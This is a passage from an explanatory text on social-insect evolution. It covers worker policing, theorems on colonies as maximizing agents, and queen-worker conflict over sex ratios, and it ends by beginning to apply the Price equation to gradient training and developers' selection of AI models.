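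Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers treat worker-laid and queen-laid eggs differently by comparing how many of each survived in the same colonies. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, tabulate the results of 24 trials in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) and 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%) remained. Because more than half of the queens' eggs also disappeared, relative survival is more informative than raw losses. Wenseleers and Ratnieks define the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the ratio of the survival rate of worker-laid eggs to that of queen-laid eggs, which here is 98.5%.

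A separate method gives almost the same figure. Workers lay an estimated 7% of the male eggs in honeybee colonies, but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

### Ten species compared

Wenseleers and Ratnieks then compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, all with one queen per colony. They dissected workers to find the share with active ovaries, and compared it with relatedness and the effectiveness of policing. Five of the species show the pattern:

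| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

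In colonies with a queen, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers had active ovaries where relatedness was higher (+0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if workers held back voluntarily to help relatives. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer workers had active ovaries where relatedness was higher (−0.79). These results held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for the species' shared ancestry.

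Ten species are a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that policing caused the restraint. But the honeybee figures are hard to explain by relatedness, since honeybee workers are the least related of the ten and the least likely to have active ovaries while the queen is present. Their equal chances of reproducing depend on policing, and competition returns when policing stops.

### Why workers police

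*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) distinguishes two explanations for why workers police each other's egg-laying. They may do so because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, or because unchecked egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive. Across more than 100 species of ants, bees and wasps, policing is more common where workers are less related to each other, as the relatedness explanation predicts.

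The hornet does not fit that explanation. Its workers have a relatedness of 0.68 to one another and therefore 0.34 to other workers' sons, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons. On relatedness alone, they should leave other workers' eggs in place. Yet in the trials that Wenseleers and Ratnieks tabulate, only 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs survived for 16 hours, compared with 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs.

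A small gain in productivity could be enough to explain such cases. Suppose a once-mated queen's colony rears 100 new queens and 100 males, ten of which are workers' sons. For a worker without sons of her own, replacing those ten with the queen's sons reduces inclusive fitness by 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 units. If policing also raises the colony's output by 2%, she gains two sisters (2 × 0.75) and two brothers (2 × 0.25), adding 2 units. Selection then favours policing even though she is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) reaches the same conclusion with a general genetic model, in which small effects on colony efficiency can overturn predictions based on relatedness.

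Productivity doesn't fully explain policing either. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* police eggs in large colonies but not in newly founded ones, although relatedness stays the same as the colony grows. Yet worker reproduction would do the most damage in the small colonies. Workers there seem not to reproduce anyway, so there may be little to police.

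If egg-eating only replaces workers' sons with the queen's, colonies that police rear no more offspring than colonies that don't. Selection between colonies then contributes nothing, and policing is not a group adaptation even by Sober and Wilson's standard. If policing spreads because it makes colonies more productive, it can meet that standard, though Gardner and Grafen would still exclude its first appearance. Biologists would need to compare the output of colonies with and without policing, because egg counts can't distinguish the two cases.

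### Words and predictions

Both sides accept the Price equation, and Clarke concludes that a biologist can switch between their vocabularies without changing any prediction about evolution. Once everyone agrees on how a trait spread, whether to call it a group adaptation is a choice of words, and more traits qualify under the lenient threshold.

Treating a group as one agent and ignoring its members changes a biologist's predictions. Clarke points out that biologists treat a pig this way, counting the pig rather than its cells. In the game where cooperators produce 6 units, their share rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. A calculation that used only the between-group term would put it at about 0.57, overstating the increase by a factor of 2.5. When selection within groups opposes selection between them at 1% of its strength, the same shortcut overstates the change by only about 1%. Selection within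 groups can therefore be called "negligible" when it is small enough for the accuracy a biologist needs. Requiring only that selection between groups be stronger than selection within them doesn't ensure that accuracy.

The two sides may also disagree about facts. Gardner and Grafen expect traits to fit together as parts of one design only where conflict is nearly absent, while Sober and Wilson allow group adaptations to evolve amid considerable conflict. Finding intricate, well-coordinated traits in a group with strong internal competition would count against Gardner and Grafen's view. Clarke doubts that anyone can devise a decisive test, because biologists have no agreed measure of design and no fixed threshold below which selection within a group counts as negligible.

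## Can a colony with sterile workers be one maximizing agent?

A colony whose workers are all sterile can pass the full test even if its members are only partly related. When one queen does all the breeding, no other member can have offspring at a nestmate's expense, so selection acts only between colonies. Twyman and Gardner proved this by extending the 2009 theorem in a paper published online in November 2025 and in print in 2026.

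### The gap in the 2009 model

Gardner and Grafen's 2009 model treats group members as interchangeable at the moment a biologist counts them. They may take different roles later, so the model can allow for some sterile workers, as when group mates draw lots to decide who breeds.

In the colonies that Wheeler called organisms, roles are already fixed when each member's expected offspring are counted. Biologists call a species obligately eusocial if development fixes each individual's caste early and irreversibly, so that a worker can never leave to found her own colony. The queen's expected number of offspring is therefore high and each worker's is zero, so the colony meets neither condition of the 2009 theorem unless it is a clone.

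Suppose every colony has one queen and nine workers, and only the queens carry a certain marker. One individual in ten carries it, but the carriers have all the offspring, so the marker's frequency seems to jump from 10% to 100%. This would happen even if all colonies were equally fit, which contradicts links I and III.

### Class reproductive value

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, calls such a change a class effect and separates it from natural selection. The marker's carriers do well because they are queens, and they would do equally well without the marker. To remove the effect, a biologist compares individuals only within their class, queens with queens and workers with workers. The total action of selection is then the sum of the results for each class, each weighted by that class's reproductive value.

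The reproductive value of a class is the probability that a gene picked at random from the distant future descends from a member of that class today. If only queens breed, it is 1 for queens and 0 for workers. In the example, every queen carries the marker, so selection has no differences among queens to act on.

Twyman and Gardner's model has M colonies, each with one queen and N workers. A colony's p-score is the average for its two classes, weighted by reproductive value:

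pᵢ = 1 × (queen's p-score) + 0 × (workers' average p-score)

The colony's p-score is therefore the queen's, and its expected reproductive success is also hers. The Price equation becomes

E(Δp) = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ)

which is the same between-group term that remains for clones and for groups with equal prospects. There is no within-colony term because the queen is the only member of the only class that counts.

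Genes for workers' behaviour can still evolve. Gardner compares them to a bull's genes for milk yield. A bull produces no milk, but it passes these genes on to daughters that do, so farmers can breed from bulls to increase milk yield. Similarly, a queen can carry and pass on genes for foraging that only workers use.

### Who controls the colony

Twyman and Gardner use the same optimization program as the 2009 model, with the colony as the agent. They consider three versions, which differ in whose genes determine the colony's phenotype. They prove link IV by introducing whole variant colonies. All six links hold in each version, but link V can hold vacuously when workers have some control.

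**Queen control.** If the queen's genes determine everything about the colony, the workers are in effect an extension of her body, so the result is the same as Grafen's for single organisms. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic.

**Worker control.** If the workers' genes determine the phenotype, improvements can reach the next generation only through the queen. The expected change in a gene's frequency is

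(effect of workers' genes on relative colony fitness) × (relatedness) × (variance in p-score among queens)

Relatedness here measures how much the workers' average p-score rises when the queen's is one unit higher.

For example, suppose queens reproduce without mating, so their daughters are genetic copies of them, but some workers in each colony are strays from the rest of the population. A gene makes workers better foragers, so a colony's output rises linearly from 2 if none of its workers carry the gene to 3 if they all do. Half the queens carry the gene. Relatedness then equals the share of workers who are the queen's own daughters.

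| Relatedness of workers to queen | Average output, queen carries the gene | Average output, queen lacks it | Share of queens with the gene in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 51% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

Lower relatedness slows the spread of the gene, but selection can favour it at any relatedness above zero. At zero relatedness, link V holds only trivially, because queens whose colonies happen to take in better foragers are no more likely than other queens to carry the gene.

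Link IV has a similar weakness when relatedness is zero, although Twyman and Gardner apply this condition only to link V. A superior colony that migrates into the population will have more offspring than other colonies, as link IV requires. But its daughter queens inherit nothing from the workers who made it superior, so the advantage disappears after one generation.

**Shared control.** If both castes' genes affect the phenotype, the expected change is

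(variance among queens) × [(effect of queen's genes) + relatedness × (effect of workers' genes)]

where each effect is measured with the other caste's genes held constant. Because relatedness reduces the weight of only one of the effects, selection can favour a gene that eventually makes every colony less productive.

Suppose half of each queen's workers are her daughters, the other half are strays from other colonies, and each colony starts with an output of 2. A new gene makes queens lay faster, which adds 0.4, but makes workers lazy, which subtracts 0.6 if all of them carry it. While the gene is rare, a carrier's colony has an output of 2 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, because only her daughters are lazy. The gene therefore spreads. Once every colony carries it, the strays are lazy too, and output is 2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.8.

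This decline is consistent with the links, because they compare colonies that exist at the same time, and at every stage colonies whose queens carry the gene outperform the others by 0.1. Average fitness fell in the same way in an earlier example, when selfish animals spread. If all the workers were copies of their queen, the first carrier's colony would have an output of only 1.8, and the gene would die out. Relatedness above zero is enough for the links to hold, but it does not guarantee that colonies improve when a gene has opposite effects in the two castes.

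### Why partly related members can share a goal

In Frank's tug-of-war model, each member can favour its own offspring, but a sterile worker has none. If she is equally related to all the young the colony might rear, her inclusive fitness depends only on how many it rears.

Suppose the workers could build either a nest in which the colony rears 20 young or one in which it rears 30. A worker with a relatedness of 0.5 to the young values these outcomes at 10 and 15, and one with a relatedness of 0.05 values them at 1 and 1.5. Both workers do better with the second nest, and so does the queen. A worker would have no stake in the choice only if its relatedness to the young were zero.

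Partly related members can therefore form a maximizing colony if only one of them breeds. They do not have to be clones or have equal prospects. However, this does not explain how worker sterility evolved.

### From one mate to many

According to Twyman and Gardner, biologists now widely accept that obligate eusociality has arisen only in lineages whose queens mated with a single male. A worker who can still breed can either raise her own young or help raise her mother's. If her mother has mated with only one male, the worker is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring (1/2), so even a small advantage in helping can favour sterility. If her mother has mated with many males, her average relatedness to her siblings approaches 1/4.

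This explanation has been disputed. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* modelled genes that make workers sterile and found no consistent advantage for single mating. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* also considered genes that slightly change a worker's probability of being sterile, and found that single mating does favour sterility when sterile workers help their relatives.

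Once workers are permanently sterile, they cannot switch to breeding, so high relatedness is no longer needed to keep them helping. Queens can then evolve to mate with many males if this makes colonies more successful. For example, several males may supply more sperm than one, allowing the queen to produce a larger workforce. Twyman and Gardner suggest that this helps explain why multiple mating has often evolved in species that already had permanent castes.

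When a queen mates with more males, her relatedness to her daughters stays at 1/2, but her workers become less related to the new queens they rear. In bees, ants and wasps, that relatedness falls from 0.75 with one father to 0.30 with ten fathers who contribute equally. It cannot fall below 0.25, because the workers and the new queens have the same mother, so the workers always have some stake in the colony's success.

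### Germ cells and body cells

Wheeler compared a colony's breeding members to germ cells and its workers to body cells. The comparison also holds for reproductive value, because body cells, like sterile workers, leave no descendants after the animal dies. *Superorganismal anisogamy* (Lehtonen and Helanterä, 2020) compares the young queens and males that leave a colony to mate with eggs and sperm, and a newly mated queen with a fertilized egg. She must produce workers before her colony can reproduce, just as a fertilized egg must first grow a body. A solitary female insect can reproduce as soon as she has mated.

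Cancer is an apparent exception, because cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body. The biologist Charles Goodnight argued that this is selection within the organism, since the cells multiply and pass on their characteristics. Gardner replies in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection* that cancer cells have zero reproductive value because their lineages die with the body. Even if a biologist counts only cells, germ cells have all the reproductive value. Cancer still harms animals, and selection between animals favours defences against it.

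Gardner makes an exception for cancers that spread between animals, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils transmit by biting. These cells can outlive their first host, so they do have reproductive value, and Gardner regards them as a separate parasite.

Because an animal's cells form a clone, a gene with opposite effects in germ cells and body cells cannot spread the way the gene for fast-laying queens and lazy workers did. Twyman and Gardner's theorem does not require the cells to be clonal once body cells can no longer found new organisms. But organisms whose cells cannot live apart seem to have arisen only from clonal groups. Twyman and Gardner cover that earlier step in a separate paper, *The clonality window* (2025).

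### Egg-laying workers and extra queens

All six links fail if workers can breed or if a colony has several breeding queens, because nestmates are then in Frank's tug-of-war again. Twyman and Gardner say that complete reproductive monopoly by a single queen is rare and has been described only in some stingless bees and ants. Worker sterility on its own is more common. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* classified 546 ant species and found completely sterile workers in 42% of them. Workers could produce only males in another 47% and both sexes in the remaining 11%.

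Estimates of how often workers breed vary widely. In 95% of the ant species with data, the same study found no offspring of workers in normally functioning colonies. But *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* cites a survey in which workers produced males alongside a queen in 69 of 90 species. That survey included bees and wasps as well as ants, but only species whose workers have functional ovaries. The two studies may also differ in how they counted species where workers' sons are very rare.

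The amount of worker reproduction matters. Honeybee workers have so few sons that their reproductive value is tiny, though above zero. The six links therefore do not hold exactly, but they may be accurate enough for most traits by Gardner and Grafen's standard, which requires selection within groups to be negligible.

### Males, age and the trouble with adding classes

The model has no males, gives every individual the same number of copies of each gene, and replaces all colonies in every generation. Twyman and Gardner think the last simplification is probably the least serious, although age differences between colonies could affect conflicts within them.

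Males are harder to add because, unlike workers, they have reproductive value. Gardner's 2015 paper gives the example of a wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the two young compete for food. A biologist must compare males with males and females with females, and there may be no meaningful way to combine the results into a single fitness for the pair. This problem doesn't arise in Twyman and Gardner's colonies because the workers' weight is zero, so queens are the only class to compare.

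Gardner and Grafen had already argued in 2009 that a sterile caste is neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clone can evolve group adaptations even if all its members breed, and even sterile workers can conflict with their queen over the colony's ratio of males to females. That conflict cannot arise in a model with only one sex.

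## What do conflicts between queens and workers over the sex ratio show?

In many ants, bees and wasps, queens and workers push the ratio of males to females in different directions. The colony doesn't act as one agent for this trait, even if it forages and builds its nest as one. Biologists have measured this conflict in real colonies since the 1970s.

### Relatedness when males have no father

Ants, bees and wasps determine sex through a system called haplodiploidy. An egg that the queen fertilizes becomes a female, with one set of genes from each parent, while an egg she leaves unfertilized becomes a male, with a single set from his mother. All of a male's sperm therefore carry the same genes.

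Two sisters with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from their mother. Their relatedness is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. A worker's brother has none of the genes she got from her father, so her relatedness to him is only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The queen passes half her genes to each child, so her relatedness to both sons and daughters is 1/2.

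If the queen mates with n unrelated males who father equal shares of her daughters, a worker shares a father with one in n of her sisters, so her average relatedness to them is 1/4 + 1/(2n). Her relatedness to her brothers stays at 1/4.

### The two preferred ratios

Trivers and Hare's *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects* (1976) combined these figures with Ronald Fisher's theory of sex ratios. Every mating involves one male and one female, so members of the scarcer sex mate more often on average. If a population gives x times as much food to young queens as to males, a unit of food given to males yields x times as many matings as a unit given to queens.

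Each party gains by shifting food towards females as long as its relatedness to females is more than x times its relatedness to males. It has nothing to gain from a shift in either direction when the two are equal:

- For the queen, 1/2 = x × 1/2, so x = 1.
- For workers with one father, 3/4 = x × 1/4, so x = 3.
- For workers with n fathers, 1/4 + 1/(2n) = x × 1/4, so x = 1 + 2/n.

| Fathers of the workers | Relatedness to sisters | Relatedness to brothers | Workers' preferred ratio (females:males) | Queen's preferred ratio |
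|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3:1 | 1:1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2:1 | 1:1 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2:1 | 1:1 |

The conflict is greatest when the queen has mated once. It has almost disappeared in honeybees, where the queen's many mates also give workers a reason to police each other's eggs.

These ratios compare the food invested in each sex, not the number of individuals. If a young queen takes three times as much food to rear as a male, a colony that rears equal numbers invests 3:1 in favour of females. The ratios also depend on the queen laying all the eggs. When some workers lay male eggs, the other workers prefer a smaller bias towards females.

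### What a colony with one goal would do

The disagreement is easier to see if we write down what each party gains. Let T be the total food that a colony puts into young queens and males, and f the share that goes to queens. With one father, the gains are:

queen's gain = T × [½f + ½(1 − f)x]

worker's gain = T × [¾f + ¼(1 − f)x]

In *Worker-queen conflict and the evolution of social insects*, Oster, Eshel and Cohen also treat the queen and the workers as competing for the same colony resources, each side to increase its own inclusive fitness.

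Twyman and Gardner define a colony's reproductive success as that of its queen. If we extend this definition to males, the colony's success is given by the queen's formula. A colony that maximized it would behave in three ways that we can check:

- It would favour males whenever the population as a whole invested more in females, which would bring the population to 1:1.
- Its ratio would not depend on how many males the queen had mated with, because the number of fathers does not appear in the queen's formula.
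- Its workers would not waste food to change the ratio that the queen had set.

Workers with interests of their own would waste food. Suppose the population invests twice as much in females as in males, and one colony divides 100 units of food equally between the sexes. A worker's gain is 62.5 and the queen's is 75. If the workers destroy some of the males and rear more young queens, they might lose 5 units of food and raise the females' share of the remainder to 75%. A worker's gain then rises to about 65.3, while the queen's falls to about 59.4. Selection on workers favours destroying the males even though it makes the colony less productive.

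A population in which workers have won is also far from the colony's optimum. At 3:1, each colony could double its reproductive success by rearing only males. The workers would neither gain nor lose, so they have no reason to do it.

If queens win, the ratio is 1:1, which is also the colony's optimum. So biologists cannot infer from a 1:1 ratio whether the colony has one goal or the queen has overpowered her workers. To find out, they have to look for resistance by the workers, or for colonies where the balance of power is different.

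Sex ratios also break one of the assumptions behind the formal links, because the value of a male depends on how many males other colonies rear. The same problem arises in solitary wasps, which have no workers, so it does not depend on conflict between queens and workers.

### Weighing ants

Trivers and Hare tested their prediction with published counts of winged males and young queens from whole ant nests. They multiplied the number of each sex by its average dry weight to estimate how much food went into raising that sex. For comparison, they applied the same method to insects in which workers should have no reason to favour females, or no way to do so.

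| Insects | Expected ratio (females:males) | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| Ants with one queen per colony (21 species) | near 3:1 if workers control it | 3.45:1 |
| Slave-making ants (2 species) | 1:1 | 1.00:1 |
| Solitary bees and wasps, from natural nests | 1:1 | 1.07:1 |
| Termites (9 species) | 1:1 | 1.62:1 |

Slave-making ants are the most informative comparison. They steal pupae from other species, and the workers that emerge rear the slave-makers' brood. These workers are unrelated to the brood, so they gain nothing by favouring females. In its own nests, the enslaved species invests about 3:1 in favour of females, but in the slave-makers' nests the queen gets the equal investment that she favours. Termites offer another comparison because they have no haplodiploidy and both sexes work, but Trivers and Hare considered their termite data too limited to support a conclusion.

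Some of the other data fit less well. In five species of bumblebee, the ratio ranged from 1.2:1 to 3.1:1. In a parasitic bumblebee that relies on another species' workers to help raise its young, the ratio was about 2:1, although the queen should have been able to get 1:1.

Dry weight is also a poor measure of the resources used to raise each sex. Trivers and Hare cite measurements on one ant species in which raising females took only about three quarters of the resources that their weight suggested. Correcting for this would reduce the average for single-queen ants from 3.45:1 to about 2.6:1. Data from solitary wasps and bees that nested in holes drilled in wood show how large the error can be. The investment ratios were 1.92:1 for the wasps and 2.11:1 for the bees when measured by dry weight, even though these species have no workers. They fell to 1.39:1 and 1.28:1 when measured by the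 volume of the cells in which the young grew.

### Other reasons for too many females

Alexander and Sherman (1977), in *Local Mate Competition and Parental Investment in Social Insects*, pointed out that multiple mating by queens, egg-laying by unmated females, and competition between relatives for mates complicate the comparison of queens' and workers' interests.

The last of these, local mate competition, could produce a bias towards females without any conflict. If brothers compete with each other for the same few mates, extra sons mostly take matings from their brothers, so the queen herself does better by rearing more daughters. Trivers and Hare had considered the related effect of inbreeding and calculated that it could not push the ratio beyond 2:1 on its own, but they accepted that more extreme ratios could arise where the young hardly disperse.

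Competition can also favour males. In species with several queens per colony, daughters often stay in or near the nest, where they compete for space and food, while sons fly away. This local resource competition makes additional daughters less valuable, so it could explain why such species invest more in males than single-queen species do. But relatedness could also explain this difference, because workers in a nest with several related queens are less strongly biased towards females.

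A more recent rival theory comes close to treating the colony as one agent. The biologists Edward O. Wilson and Martin Nowak proposed that queens control the sex ratio, that workers have no conflict with them, and that the ratio maximizes the number of offspring that mate. Bourke (2015) argues that this proposal contradicts Fisher's theory, because such a ratio would not be stable even if queens had complete control.

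To illustrate the objection, suppose that rearing a young queen takes 3 units of food, rearing a male takes 1, and each mates once. A colony with 120 units rears 30 of each, and all 60 mate. If every colony does this, the population puts three times as much food into young queens as into males, as the ants seem to do. But a mother queen who used the same food to rear 120 males would have nearly 120 offspring that mate, because the other colonies supply plenty of young queens. Genes for rearing more males would therefore spread.

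Averages for whole species can't easily separate these explanations, since species differ in many ways besides relatedness.

### Comparing colonies in one population

In 1990 and 1991, Boomsma and Grafen proposed a better test, split sex-ratio theory, which compares colonies within a single population. The relevant quantity is relatedness asymmetry, a worker's relatedness to the females she rears divided by her relatedness to the males. This ratio is 3 when the queen has mated once and 2 when she has mated twice.

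Suppose 70% of queens have mated once and 30% twice, and all colonies have the same amount of food. If the once-mated queens' colonies rear only females and the others rear only males, the population's investment in females and males is 70:30, or 2.33:1. A unit of food spent on males is then worth 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58 to any worker. A unit spent on females is worth 0.75 to a worker whose queen mated once and 0.50 to a worker whose queen mated twice. Workers in both kinds of colony therefore do best by specializing in this way. With some other proportions, one kind of colony specializes and the other rears both sexes.

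This test avoids many of the earlier problems because colonies in the same population usually have similar mating habits, and an error in estimating the resources needed to raise a female affects them all in the same way. A colony that maximized its own reproductive success would have no reason to adjust its sex ratio to the number of fathers.

The first evidence that colonies adjust their sex ratios to the number of fathers came from a Finnish population of the wood ant *Formica truncorum*, in which each colony has one queen. Sundström (1994), in *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants*, found that most colonies produced mainly one sex, and that colonies whose queens had mated several times produced a larger proportion of males. This matches the theory, but it doesn't show whether the workers or the queens were responsible, because queens that mate more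 often might lay more male eggs.

Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, examined that possibility in a related species, *Formica exsecta*, by comparing the eggs queens laid with the brood workers reared. Workers eliminated males and favored young queens when the queen had mated once, but not when she had mated several times. The bias was strong enough to hamper later research on both species. Keller, Sundström and Chapuisat could collect enough queen pupae from only three *F. exsecta* and four *F. truncorum* colonies with multiply mated queens, because such colonies reared mostly or only males.

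The *F. exsecta* workers removed males in the colonies where doing so benefited the workers, and left them alone where it would not have. This difference is hard to explain by a goal that all the colonies share. Destroyed brood alone would not prove much, because a colony with a single goal might also remove surplus young when food ran short.

Workers can also change the sex ratio without killing males, because a fertilized egg can develop into a queen or a worker depending on how the colony rears it. Hammond, Bruford and Bourke (2002), in *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development*, studied a population of the ant *Leptothorax acervorum* in which some colonies have one queen and others have several. Workers reared mainly queens in the single-queen colonies, where relatedness asymmetry was higher, and mainly males in the multiple-queen colonies.

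### When the queen sets the ratio

Trivers and Hare thought that ant workers would usually win because they feed the brood and greatly outnumber the queen. *Worker-queen conflict and sex ratio theory in social Hymenoptera* (Bulmer and Taylor, 1981) questioned this reasoning because the queen decides which eggs to fertilize, and therefore which become female. If she lays too few female eggs, the workers must rear males or leave food unused.

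In *Queen control of sex ratio in fire ants* (2001), Passera, Aron and colleagues tested the queens' power over the sex ratio by swapping queens between two kinds of colony of the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, those that rear mainly males and those that rear mainly females. If workers had controlled the ratio, each colony should have kept its old bias. Instead the biases quickly reversed, within five weeks according to Wong's *Fire Ant Queens Call the Shots in Battle of the Sexes*. The two kinds of queen also laid eggs with strongly different sex ratios.

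This species had been one of Trivers and Hare's best cases for worker control, with a ratio of 3.54:1 by dry weight. Passera and colleagues place its ratio between those that queens and workers favour. Their experiment shows that queens can force workers to rear males, but it does not explain why only some queens do so, when all are equally related to their sons and daughters.

In a third species of *Formica*, both queens and workers influence the sex ratio. Rosset and Chapuisat (2006), in *Sex Allocation Conflict in Ants*, studied *Formica selysi* along the river Rhône in Switzerland. They used genetic markers to sex eggs from 31 colonies and compared them with the pupae that the workers later reared. The eggs were 99% male in colonies that specialized in males and 91% female in colonies that specialized in females. Relatedness asymmetry was almost the same in the two groups (2.61 and 2.59),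 so the workers were not causing the colonies to specialize in different sexes.

The workers still had some influence. The proportion of females was higher among pupae than among eggs, which suggests that workers had destroyed some of the males. The population's ratio of investment in females to investment in males was 1.36:1, between the queens' preferred 1:1 and the 1.87:1 that the workers' average relatedness would favour.

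Rosset and Chapuisat suggest that the queens' power comes from when they lay their eggs. In spring, the queens lay the eggs that will become males and new queens, and later in the year they lay those that will become workers. A queen can therefore withhold female eggs in spring without leaving the colony short of workers. In species that rear males, new queens and workers at the same time, the queen has to supply female eggs, and workers can raise more of them as queens.

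It is less clear how much such conflicts harm a colony. In *F. selysi*, colonies that specialized in males were about as productive as those that specialized in females, so forcing the workers to rear males does not seem to reduce productivity much. The evidence against a colony having a single goal comes mainly from the opposing changes that queens and workers make to the sex ratio, rather than from measured losses.

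### How much relatedness explains

Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, combined published tests of split sex-ratio theory from the 27 usable studies among more than 700 they searched. For seven species, they could measure the correlation between a colony's sex ratio and its relatedness asymmetry. A positive correlation means colonies with higher asymmetry reared more females, as workers would prefer.

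| Species | Source of the variation | Colonies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formica exsecta* (ant) | number of mates | 42 | 0.52 |
| *Formica truncorum* (ant) | number of mates | 17 | 0.75 |
| *Lasius niger* (ant) | number of mates | 64 | −0.05 |
| *Bombus hypnorum* (bumblebee) | number of mates | 11 | 0.08 |
| *Augochlorella striata* (sweat bee) | daughter replaces queen | 38 | 0.44 |
| *Halictus rubicundus* (sweat bee) | daughter replaces queen | 47 | 0.79 |
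| *Lasioglossum laevissimum* (sweat bee) | daughter replaces queen | 36 | 0.30 |

When a daughter replaces the queen, the workers rear their sister's young. A worker is equally related (3/8) to her full sister's sons and daughters, so the relatedness asymmetry drops from 3 to 1 and she no longer has a reason to favour females.

The average correlation was 0.457, so relatedness asymmetry explained 20.9% of the variation in sex ratios among colonies. This is a strong result for ecology and evolution, where studies explain 3.6% of the variation on average. But it comes from only seven species, and two of them show almost no effect, including *Lasius niger*, which has the largest sample.

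The number of queens in a colony explained another 5% in a separate set of 15 species. This result is weaker, because it lost statistical significance once Meunier and colleagues allowed for studies that might have gone unpublished. Queen number also varies with many other things. In the ant *Pheidole pallidula*, single-queen colonies tend to rear males and multiple-queen colonies tend to rear females, with a correlation of −0.86 in one study. This is the reverse of what the theory predicts. But relatedness asymmetry did not differ significantly between the two kinds of colony, and the more productive colonies reared females, so differences in resources may explain the pattern.

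Local competition for mates and resources explained 25.1% of the sex-ratio variation in the ten ant species where biologists had tested it, about as much as relatedness asymmetry explained in the seven species where they had tested that. Both explanations can be true, because competition changes the ratio that a queen would prefer, while relatedness asymmetry makes the workers prefer a different ratio from hers. So evidence for local competition in one ant species doesn't undermine the evidence for conflict in another.

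About 80% of the variation in sex ratio remains unexplained even where relatedness asymmetry differs among colonies. Some of it is probably chance, and some may be due to queens limiting the supply of female eggs. Sex ratios also fluctuate from year to year for reasons biologists don't understand. *Between-year variation in population sex ratio* (2011) compared 47 species and found larger fluctuations in those with more complex breeding systems.

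The data are therefore too noisy to predict what a particular colony will do. But they are enough to reject the claim that all colonies share one goal for this trait, because a single clear case of workers adjusting the sex ratio to their own relatedness contradicts it.

### One agent for some traits

A mature fire ant colony contains about 220,000 workers, according to *The Reproductive Biology of Fire Ant Societies*. Although queens in this species force workers to rear males, the workers build a mound full of chambers above their underground nest, defend a territory against other colonies, search it for food and share what they find.

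The two formulas show how both can be true. If the workers find a way to collect 10% more food, T rises by 10%, and so do the queen's gain and the workers' gain, whatever the sex ratio in the colony or the population. A better nest that saves more of the brood has the same effect. Queens and workers therefore agree on any change that raises T and doesn't change f, and a biologist can predict such traits by asking what would make the colony most productive. Queens and workers disagree about f, so to predict the sex ratio the biologist has to ask who controls it.

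Bourke attributes a general version of this argument to Boomsma, who holds that conflict within such colonies affects how members divide resources but not how they acquire them. On this view, a colony remains an organism despite disputes over the sex ratio, much as two business partners may quarrel over the profits and still want the business to do well. Bourke thinks conflict matters more, because it can keep a colony from becoming fully integrated.

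The separation fails when a trait changes both T and f. For example, the workers who gave up 5 units of food for a higher share of females made the colony less productive. In Rautiala and Gardner's model, the conflict can also damage traits that queens and workers agree on, because some mutations affect several traits at once.

Queens and workers may even disagree over how the colony grows. Most models of the conflict treat the colony's decisions as fixed, but in an annual colony the workers must first rear more workers and later switch to rearing queens and males. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* (Avila, Fromhage and Lehmann, 2019) models these decisions over the colony's whole life. In this model, the queen wins the conflict over the sex ratio, while the workers determine how large the colony becomes and how much it produces. A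 biologist studying such a colony would need to know which party controlled each decision, including some that appear to be only about efficiency.

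## Do gradient training and developers' choices satisfy the theorems' assumptions?

Ordinary gradient training breaks at least one of the theorems' assumptions. Developers' choices among models could satisfy them all, but only under conditions that poorly match commercial AI development. Both processes still resemble natural selection closely enough for some of the six links to hold.

An AI model responds according to its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. In gradient training, a computer repeatedly scores the model's output and changes the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. In developer selection, people and firms choose which whole models to keep, copy, modify or drop. The theorems concern populations whose members reproduce at different rates, so anyone who applies them to AI has to say what the population is.

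### One equation for selection and learning

Steven Frank, who devised the tug-of-war model of grabbing, has also compared natural selection with methods for training neural networks. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of either process as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

- θ is the list of values that change, which are the average traits of a population or the weights of a network. Δθ is the change in one step.
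- f is the force, the slope of performance with respect to each value.
- M is the metric, which determines how far the values move in response to a given slope.
- b is the bias, which covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps.
- ξ is random noise that averages zero.

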